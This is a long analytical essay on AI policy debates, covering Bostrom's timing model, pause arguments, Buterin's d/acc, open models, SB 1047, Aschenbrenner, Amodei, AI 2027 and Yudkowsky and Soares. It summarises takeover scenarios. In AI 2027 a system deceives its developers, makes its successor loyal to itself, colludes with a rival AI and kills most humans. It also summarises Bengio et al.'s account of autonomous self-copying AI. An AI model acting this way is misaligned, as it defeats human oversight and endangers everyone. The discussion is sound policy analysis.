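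Bostrom finds that the best plan is often to build a system capable of AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up once the system exists, because developers can test it directly and use it to help with the research. In several of his scenarios, researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year. The advice depends heavily on this expected burst of progress, which nobody has yet observed. It also requires someone to be able to pause once the system exists, and Bostrom says that any developer's lead is only a few months.

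Nick Bostrom doesn't claim that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supports any particular policy. In the original PDF, he wrote that it "becomes clear" that people will live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the forum version he wrote "plausible" instead, which fits the evidence better.

The strongest objections concern what the calculation leaves out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that people now alive also want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. A count of their remaining years ignores these interests. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but he thought it worth analysing one part of ethics at a time. Another commenter worried about fates worse than death, such as a few people controlling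 AI and keeping everyone else in permanent servitude. If such outcomes are likely, the simple model's 97% limit is far too high.

People who want to live longer may also have other options. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, recommend preserving one's brain after death, which they consider a better bet than an AI nobody can control. Bostrom accepts that advances in preservation or ordinary longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but notes that hardly anyone signs up for preservation and that longevity research has been slow.

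Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Bostrom argues that an earlier launch is generally in the interests of the old, the sick and the poor, because they have less to lose, but he acknowledges that their wishes may differ. For example, the mathematician Olle Häggström, at 58, fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent".

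The difference between Bostrom's two papers also makes it important who decides. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. An ageing company head could therefore have a personal reason to hurry, even if he believed the danger was real.

### Whether a pause would end the chance itself

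All these calculations treat a delay as temporary. A pause that might become permanent is far more harmful, because if it did, people now alive would never get the cures. The pseudonymous author wolajacy made this case in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, posted on LessWrong on 30 November 2026. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and argues that a pause now would probably mean it is never built.

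1. Only two fundamental forces drive AI forward: Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and rising investment.
2. Recent progress looks exponential mainly because investment has grown so fast.
3. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, which are easily frightened, so it would be hard to restart once it stopped.
4. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, with only Moore's law left to drive progress.

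The chance that a pause becomes permanent could outweigh a large gain in safety. Bostrom's simple model can illustrate this with a 20% risk of extinction and a 10% chance that the pause becomes permanent. Not counting deaths during the pause, it would have to cut the extinction risk to about 11% to be worthwhile for people now alive. If the chance of permanence were 1%, a cut to about 19% would be enough.

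wolajacy gives good reasons to expect a slump, since investors who are paying for rapid growth may well leave when it stops. The step from a slump to a permanent end is much weaker. Even if chips were the only thing still improving, they would keep making it cheaper to start again. If the cost of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $310 million in ten years. Chip development might slow without AI companies' money, but it would have to slow drastically to keep such a run out of reach forever.

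The first step also leaves out better algorithms, which researchers could keep developing during a slump. Bostrom worries that hardware and algorithms will continue to improve during a pause and that AI will advance explosively when the pause ends, which would be the opposite of a winter. AI also recovered from each of the four slumps that LeCun blamed on hype, which is mildly reassuring.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks AI development, once paused, is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

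Bostrom describes how a pause might also become a "de facto permaban". If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, they and their successors may each prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, except under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. The danger is therefore greatest for a strictly enforced global ban with no agreed way to end it.

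A pause by one company carries much less of this danger. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its rivals don't pause too. The company would still have customers and a research team. Investors might value it less, but a lower valuation would not end AI development.

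### The numbers that decide the answer

Anyone who gives full weight to future generations should accept a long delay for a small cut in extinction risk, provided that the delay isn't likely to become permanent. For people who count only those now alive, the answer depends mostly on how much risk a year of extra work removes. If the risk is 20% and a year's work eliminates a tenth of it, the first year of delay cuts the risk by 2 percentage points. That is well above the 0.76 points needed to offset the deaths caused by waiting, even if AI could prevent every death. If the risk is 2%, the same work cuts it by only 0.2 points, and the delay saves lives on balance only if AI would prevent less than about a quarter of deaths.

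Nobody has measured how many lives a delay would cost or save, and even people who want to slow AI down disagree about how many it would save. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years, but reads Amodei as expecting that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. If Lifland is right, each year of delay removes only a little of the risk, so a long delay makes sense mainly for people who think the risk is high or who care about future generations.

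The medical benefit is also uncertain, but it affects the answer less than the extinction risk does. Raising *f* from 10% to 100% raises the break-even point tenfold, while estimates of extinction risk range from less than 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, a thousandfold difference.

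## Openness, defence and national advantage, late 2023 to 2024

In late 2023 and 2024 several writers rejected the choice, assumed in the calculations about delay, between speeding up and slowing down AI as a whole. They argued about which technologies to accelerate, who should be able to inspect and run the models, and which country should have them first.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) a month after Andreessen's manifesto, and Fortune (2023) described it as a response. Buterin agrees with much of the manifesto. He points out that on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, even the drops during the world wars are small next to the overall rise. He thinks that delaying technology by a decade would be extremely harmful, and that the American drug regulator is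 far too cautious.

But he doesn't think the problems caused by progress solve themselves. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed a treaty, and solar panels became cheap because people worried about the climate and paid for research. He expects companies pursuing profit to neglect some useful technologies, so people have to choose them deliberately.

He also thinks AI is unlike earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake ours. He fears that humans could go extinct, survive only as the pets of superintelligent machines, or live under dictatorship. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, but robot armies and automated surveillance would remove that check.

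His answer is defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, without relying on a central authority. He sorts them into four kinds:

- Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when long supply chains fail, which he expects would cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- Biological defence includes air filters, the monitoring of wastewater for viruses, and vaccines that people can make locally.
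- Cyber defence includes secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs, which let you prove that you are a citizen of a country, for example, without revealing which citizen.
- Information defence includes Twitter's Community Notes, which favours corrections that users across the political spectrum approve.

Buterin cares about the balance between attack and defence for political reasons as well as for safety. Where attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may then keep the power. He thinks Switzerland can leave so much to its cantons and referendums partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. The example is only suggestive, since many mountainous countries have had harsh governments. His better argument is that if clean indoor air and fast vaccines could stop an epidemic, governments would have less reason to order people to stay at home.

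It is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. A program that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first, and research for a vaccine may also help somebody make a virus. Buterin admits that defensive and offensive technologies overlap but doesn't think this defeats the principle. His view is reasonable for air filters, which are of little use to an attacker, but the principle gives much less guidance on AI itself.

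Buterin calls d/acc a more selective kind of e/acc, but he also dislikes e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology, which seems to him to rest on the assumption that the strongest country will reliably be on the right side. He wants humans to stay in charge, whereas the founders of e/acc professed no particular loyalty to biological life. He isn't attached to the human body as it is, though, and would prefer to reach superintelligence through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps, eventually, uploaded minds.

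Buterin rejects two other routes. The first is a single international body that builds superintelligence for everybody. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would rather let one group monopolise advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay every time, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, though the respondents were not a representative sample of the public. The second route is to have many competing AIs that keep each other in check. Ethereum needed deliberate effort to reduce one dominant program's share from over 70% to under 45%, and he fears that a self-improving AI would pull ahead too fast for such an effort to work.

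Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observed that Buterin's essay combines ideas often thought to be in tension and can't be reduced to "stop" or "go faster". The critics Buterin found most persuasive replied that if superintelligence is only six years away, there isn't time to rely on building defences alone, and governments must also slow the dangerous work. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he accepted that this objection needed an answer. He would start with legal liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI. If that seemed too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation each week, and nobody could authorise one chip without authorising all of them.

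This design prevents favouritism, because no country could keep its own machines running while switching off a rival's. But since all three signatures are necessary, any one body could halt the world's AI by refusing to sign, for any reason. Chips already in use would also be exempt unless replaced.

### Open models or guarded ones

An earlier and shorter text, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, shares Buterin's distrust of small groups with great power. It came out at the end of October 2023, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit. It concedes that people can abuse openly available models, but argues that they can abuse proprietary ones too, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It calls openness "an antidote, not a poison", and favours it so that independent researchers can study the risks, regulators can monitor large systems, and new companies can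 compete. It also warns that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power.

Public scrutiny has worked well for ordinary software, where outsiders find flaws in published code and users install the repairs. It works less well for open-weight models, because a criminal who has downloaded a model that helps with fraud has no reason to replace it with a safer version, and the developer can't take it back. Openness therefore helps more with faults that users want to fix, such as biased answers, than with abilities that some users want to exploit.

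The statement gathered 1,821 signatures. LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta signed, as did Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral and Anjney Midha of Andreessen's firm. Meta and Mistral both released open-weight models, so they had a commercial interest in openness. But the industry critic Joy Buolamwini also signed, along with Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. Unusually, some of the people most concerned with present harms were on the same side as the investors. The signatories agreed on less than the slogan suggests, and acknowledged "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released".

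The same month, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) circulated a very different programme in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which called for governments to supervise the most capable systems closely. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

They explain how a disaster could happen, which the extinction statement did not. Developers may give a system the wrong goal by accident, as in the vacuum cleaner example. If the system can act autonomously, it could earn money, win people's trust and copy itself across servers, as computer worms already do. Even if the system doesn't scheme, people may gradually hand over control if companies that check their AI's decisions lose business to companies that don't.

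Bengio and colleagues ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety, which supports a large increase, but they don't derive the figure of one third. A company could also meet the target partly by relabelling existing work.

Their proposals for governments are more precise. Before taking risky steps, developers would have to present a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that their plans keep the danger within acceptable limits. The burden of proof would be on them, as it is on aircraft makers. Outside auditors would have access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to require licences, halt development, and demand security that could withstand another state's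 hackers. Until such laws exist, companies should publish "if-then" commitments to take specific precautions if tests find specific dangerous abilities.

The if-then approach avoids much of the disagreement about timing, because someone who thinks dangerous AI is 50 years away can accept a rule that takes effect only when it arrives. The difficulty is telling when it has arrived. Bengio and colleagues admit that tests can show a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, so they ask for wide safety margins.

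A company can't protect a model from foreign spies and also let anybody download it, so the two programmes conflict over frontier models. Elsewhere they conflict much less than their supporters' rhetoric suggests, since Bengio and colleagues want to avoid burdening small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. The dispute over frontier models continued, and another letter in July 2026 was about open-weight models.

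### The Right to Warn letter

Outsiders know less about AI companies than employees do, which limits what they can assess. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had connections with Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

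The employees list risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, but their main argument is about information. Companies know a lot about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and have little obligation to tell anyone. Employees could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers were not yet illegal. The letter asks companies to commit to four principles:

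1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have already earned.
2. They will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will let employees raise concerns publicly, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. They will not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

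The last principle is the most demanding. The signatories accept that employees should use the anonymous channel first once it exists, but want them to be free to take their concerns to the public until then. The letter doesn't specify who decides whether a secret is "risk-related", which could reasonably worry a company. There is also some tension in asking for voluntary promises from companies that the signatories themselves say have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Bengio and colleagues had asked regulators to require whistleblower protection, which would deal with this.

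These people had more to lose than most signatories of earlier statements, since an OpenAI employee could lose a job and valuable shares, while a professor who signed the pause letter risked some mockery. The anonymous signatures make the letter harder to check, but they are also mild evidence for its complaint that staff feared retaliation.

### The fight over SB 1047

In early 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Developers would have had to test these models for safety before release and would have been liable if they took too little care. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). The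 Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would also have had to be able to shut down the models they directly controlled. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system.

Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Wiener argued that governments usually wait for technology to do damage and then wring their hands. The bill was milder than the *Science* paper's proposals because it would not have required developers to get a licence.

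Mozilla and two organisations that share AI models and tools, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, submitted joint comments on the bill. When the legislature passed it in August, Mozilla (2024) urged Governor Newsom to consider the "serious harms" it might do to open-source development. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's position as the global centre of the industry.

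Buterin disagreed that the bill threatened open source, because its cost threshold was so high that even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below it. The duty to shut models down also applied only to those a developer directly controlled, which seemed to exclude copies on other people's computers. Liability was a more serious worry for anyone planning a very large open-weight model, since a developer can't supervise how other people use downloaded copies.

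OpenAI also opposed the bill, although Altman had called for regulation the year before. Its opposition counts against the charge of regulatory capture, at least in this case, since the bill would have mostly affected the big companies. It also suggests that a company head's general support for regulation is a poor guide to whether the company will support a particular law.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used for anything risky.

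The two objections imply opposite changes to the bill. If small models can be dangerous, it should have covered more of them, but if only risky uses matter, it should have covered less of what large models do. A legislature could make both changes by regulating uses instead of models. That would work for medical advice or bank loans, where the user has to follow the law, but it would do little about a terrorist who wants help with a virus, or about a system that escapes control before anyone uses it.

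Newsom's point about cost soon looked stronger. Three months later, Buterin noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model about as good as the best available for only $6 million, far below the bill's threshold. New models such as OpenAI's o1 were also shifting costs from training to the computation a model does while answering. Buterin concluded that the bill was too closely tied to the technology of the moment. This was a good reason to let a regulator update the threshold, but a weaker reason to have no rule in the meantime.

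### Aschenbrenner's race

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) argued for speed on grounds that had little to do with medicine or markets. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI and had since founded a firm that invests in AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he stood to profit if investors believed him.

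It starts from the trends that computing power for training was growing by about half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year and algorithms were improving at about the same rate, so effective computing power grew about tenfold a year. Bengio and colleagues, who wanted far more caution, used figures that imply nearly the same rate. In their paper, spending on the leading models tripled each year, while chips became 1.4 times as cost-effective and algorithms 2.5 times as efficient, which multiplies to a 10.5-fold annual increase.

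Aschenbrenner wrote that AI went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He argued that another jump of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and that hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI could then do AI research and fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one year or less.

The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage that superintelligence could bring. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 or 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could produce a similar lead within a few years, perhaps one large enough to let a country disable a rival's nuclear weapons. He also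 argues that a dictator who developed superintelligence first might never lose power.

The analogy leaves out the decades the coalition had spent building its weapons and training people to use them. A superintelligence would start with only designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to close the gap quickly, so his timetable depends on how fast those factories could be built as well as on how clever the AI is.

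He does take safety seriously, and thinks the United States might need to pause for six months during the rapid progress, but that only a country with a comfortable lead could do so. With a two-year lead it could use some of the time to work on alignment, but with two months it would have to race. He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful", because each side would fear that the other was about to break it.

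Aschenbrenner's advice could create the tight race he fears. If Chinese leaders also came to believe that a few months' lead could mean permanent domination, they would have strong reason to speed up and to steal what they could. He thinks they will reach that conclusion anyway, and he wants much better security at American laboratories to protect the lead. But if he is wrong about their intentions, a public declaration that America "must win" might help persuade them.

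Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have been more accurate than his political ones. He expected models to gain a lot from extra computation while answering, and o1 did so within months. He was also right that China could compete. He expected it to do so by outbuilding America and stealing its algorithms, but DeepSeek's low costs suggest that Chinese researchers could also find efficient methods of their own. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (May 2026), Dubach judged Aschenbrenner's account more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Washington had loosened export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten security. His dates for AGI (2027) and a government-run AGI project (2027 or 2028) had not yet passed by December 2026.

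### Amodei's compressed century

Anthropic's Dario Amodei also expected very capable AI soon, but his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about its benefits. He writes that he had avoided the subject partly because AI companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and says it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

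Unlike Andreessen, Amodei spends much of the essay on what intelligence can't do. Cells grow at their own pace, some data don't exist yet, and clinical trials need patients and time. He therefore rejects the idea that superhuman AI would transform everything within days.

He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks many more clever researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten times the normal rate, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. He doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments must be done in sequence.

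The argument depends mostly on the tenfold figure. Amodei supports it with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which is based on a bacterial defence that scientists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to put to use. Perhaps cleverer people would have seen its use sooner, but successful ideas look obvious in hindsight. Amodei also blames some delays on scientists' failure to support promising work, which more intelligence wouldn't necessarily fix.

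He also predicts the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, the prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, and notes that death rates have been dropping by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%, so his forecast requires AI to do more than compress a century of current progress. The lifespan forecast has even weaker support. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died, and Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different problem.

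Amodei thinks market forces will deliver most of the benefits anyway, and that the risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a good future, so his argument isn't a case for going as fast as possible. On that view, safety work is the best way to get the cures, but he doesn't work out how much delay it would justify.

The medical predictions can't be checked yet, because Amodei's five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists. His date for that has slipped a little. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote in January 2026 that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. By then AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei cited an estimate by METR, which measures AI abilities, that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about four hours, with a 50% success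 rate. That was well short of working alone for weeks, though models have improved a good deal since.

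## Rival accounts of what advanced AI will do, 2025 to 2026

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both based their proposals on the expectation that very capable AI would arrive within a few years. Someone who shares their values but expects AI to spread through the economy over several decades will want quite different rules. In 2025 and 2026 several writers described what they expected AI to do in enough detail for others to check, and their descriptions explain much of the disagreement about whether to slow AI down.

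### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a fictional story of the next few years, almost month by month. They predict that superhuman AI will have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance at OpenAI and left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He also signed the Right to Warn letter. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that he got many things wrong in an earlier forecast, but he correctly predicted limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT.

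In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research.

1. In early 2026, AI agents do much of the coding, and research goes 50% faster than it would without them.
2. By March 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman programmer. It runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed.
3. By September 2027, a newer system is better than people at research itself. OpenBrain now makes a year's worth of progress every week.
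4. This system has picked up goals in training that nobody chose. OpenBrain relies on it to align its successor, and it plans to make the successor loyal to itself. The work is too fast and complicated for people to follow.

Chinese spies have stolen one of OpenBrain's models, so a Chinese rival is only months behind. When OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, a small committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop and investigate.

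In the "race" ending, they continue. The successor is so useful that officials give it factories, robots and influence over policy. It makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and the two build a joint system called Consensus-1. In mid-2030 this system decides that people are an obstacle and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of its AI system use to coordinate, catches the system lying and shuts it down. Outside researchers help build a weaker system that reasons in plain English that people can read, and OpenBrain builds aligned superintelligence from there. Everyone survives, but the committee ends up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider that dangerous too and don't recommend this path.

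The story depends heavily on the step from automated coding to automated research. If researchers spend 40% of their time coding and AI takes over 90% of that, they save 36% of their time and work about 1.6 times as fast (1/0.64). Even if AI did all the coding instantly, they would work only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of their work would remain. Research would go much faster only if AI also chose the experiments, interpreted them and got more out of each one. Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for this limit. Their superhuman programmers supply the labour of 1.5 million people (50,000 × 30) but speed up research only fourfold, because experiments still need time and computing power.

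AI was doing most of Anthropic's programming by January 2026, so this first step came roughly on schedule, but that doesn't show that the later steps will.

### How the dates moved

A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole story has an 11% chance. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but thinks working through a specific hypothesis is useful even when it is unlikely. He also says the timetable in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

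By the time AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their median forecasts later, though they still considered 2027 the single most likely year. In November 2025 Kokotajlo's estimate was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. A new version of their forecasting model, released that December, put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because they now expected less help from AI before that point. Early in 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the superhuman programmer due in March 2027 would arrive in about March 2028. In the spring they moved their estimates earlier, because coding agents were improving faster than they had expected.

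These revisions deserve credit, since many forecasters never check their predictions. But the dates also moved so much because the model was sensitive to assumptions that nobody could measure well, a criticism the pseudonymous physicist titotal made in June 2025. The original model tracked the length of tasks AI could complete, and in one version each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.4 months, then 4.9, and an infinite number of doublings fit into 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months. Such a model predicts superhuman coding within five years almost regardless of how good AI is today. There is some reason for the assumption, since a person who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills to manage a two-month one, but a few years of data can't confirm it.

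### AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as "AI 2027". They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and with people still in charge.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates what AI can do from what people do with it. A laboratory invents a better method, companies turn it into products, and organisations then change how they work to use them. The first stage can be quick while the last is slow. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took around 40 years. In 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but by one estimate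 it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent skill came from doctors who had spotted the infection themselves. Hospitals have good reason to test the next such program for longer. The need for real-world data also limits how fast AI can learn some things. Developers of driverless cars needed years to collect data from real roads, however skilled their programmers were.

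The essay's argument about control starts by distinguishing intelligence from power. A capable system can do great damage only if it has access to something important, and people decide whether to grant that access. A company will normally try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, and can limit its permissions, monitor it and keep a way to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many future jobs to consist of this kind of supervision. They doubt that an AI system would behave perfectly through years of minor tasks and then act against its owners.

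This view leads them to oppose non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI in the hands of a few trusted organisations. They think it will fail, because training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, and that it would make the world more fragile in the meantime. If everyone's safety depends on a few companies keeping their models secret, one theft is enough to cause a crisis nobody has prepared for. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society so that it can absorb attacks and accidents. Email providers, for example, can block fraudulent messages regardless of which model wrote them. This approach is close to Buterin's defensive acceleration. It works best against frequent, small harms, because people can learn from the early cases, whereas an engineered virus would give them much less time to do so.

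Scott Alexander and his "AI 2027" co-authors replied in July 2025 with "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". They pointed out that doctors and lawyers were already consulting chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. More importantly, they argued, the scenario in "AI 2027" depends on AI companies, which adopt AI faster than anyone else, so slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't delay an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory.

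### What 2026 did to that account, and the joint text

Narayanan and Kapoor's account has held up best on the economy. The surveys George cited in early 2026 found little effect on employment over three years in which models had improved enormously, so capability did grow faster than adoption.

They were less accurate about capability. They predicted that AI would far outperform human experts, as it had in chess, in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for generations. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, whose solution Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, credits to an internal OpenAI model. A defender could say that mathematics resembles chess, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment or a regulator. That is a fair defence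 of their view of medicine, but a weaker defence of their view of AI research, much of which consists of writing code and running experiments on computers.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint piece in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another "AI 2027" author, on what they agreed about. All five thought AI would be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do everything people can, at least as well as they can. They thought strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon, but that it might not arrive this decade. They expected models to score near the maximum on most existing tests soon, though these models might still fail at ordinary tasks. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI shouldn't make important decisions or control critical systems. They also wanted transparency, outside audits, governments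 that understand the industry, and monitoring for any secret intelligence explosion.

The agreement is useful because people who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2050 can both support audits and whistleblower protection now. They still disagree about drastic measures such as a halt to training, which one group considers sensible and the other reckless.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

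Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, a month before the Superintelligence Statement called for a prohibition. They don't forecast dates. They think the outcome is easy to predict even though the path to it is hard to predict, just as everyone knows an ice cube will melt though nobody can say where each molecule will go.

Yudkowsky had argued in 2023 that AI would be indifferent to people, and the book gives a fuller argument for this. Engineers choose a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until an AI system performs well. They don't write the system's goals, and they can't tell from the numbers what those goals are. Training on difficult tasks rewards systems that keep going and work around obstacles, so a successful system will behave as though it wants things. But many different goals would have produced the same behaviour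 during training, and they lead to different behaviour only when the system has options it didn't have before.

The main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving children, and a taste for sugar helped because sweet food was rich in energy. Their descendants invented contraception, and artificial sweeteners that satisfy the taste without providing the energy. Nobody could easily have predicted sweeteners from watching early humans eat fruit. Similarly, an AI system trained to be helpful might develop a goal that only resembled helpfulness, and once it was powerful it might find a way to achieve that goal without people. Almost any such goal would be easier to reach with more resources and no interference.

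They propose a treaty that would put all large concentrations of AI chips under international monitoring and stop the race to superintelligence. They suggest eight of the most advanced chips available in 2024 as a safe limit for unmonitored use. Running at a realistic 40% of their top speed, eight such chips could perform about 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a year. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would take eight chips some 200 years. But if algorithms kept becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year, the figure Bengio and colleagues used, then after less than six years eight chips could achieve the same result in one year. They therefore also want to ban research into more efficient AI, which would mean policing papers and ideas as well as machines. The treaty would reach far beyond the big companies, since many university departments own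 more than eight chips.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, found the book disappointing. He thought the evolution analogy was weak because AI developers have far more control than evolution did. They can choose the training examples, look inside the system, and retrain it when they dislike what they see. He also objected that the authors treat any misalignment as catastrophic. This objection seems right, at least about the analogy. People use contraception, yet most still love the children they have. The analogy supports the claim that trained systems will end up with somewhat different goals from the intended ones, but not the claim that those goals will leave no room for people.

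Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, criticised the book's claim that humanity gets only one attempt, which Yudkowsky had also made in his 2023 article. The claim is most plausible if AI jumps suddenly from harmless to unstoppable, and she complained that the book doesn't contain a proper argument for such a jump. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that even if progress is gradual, some system must be the first that could win a conflict with humanity, and nobody can safely rehearse for that.

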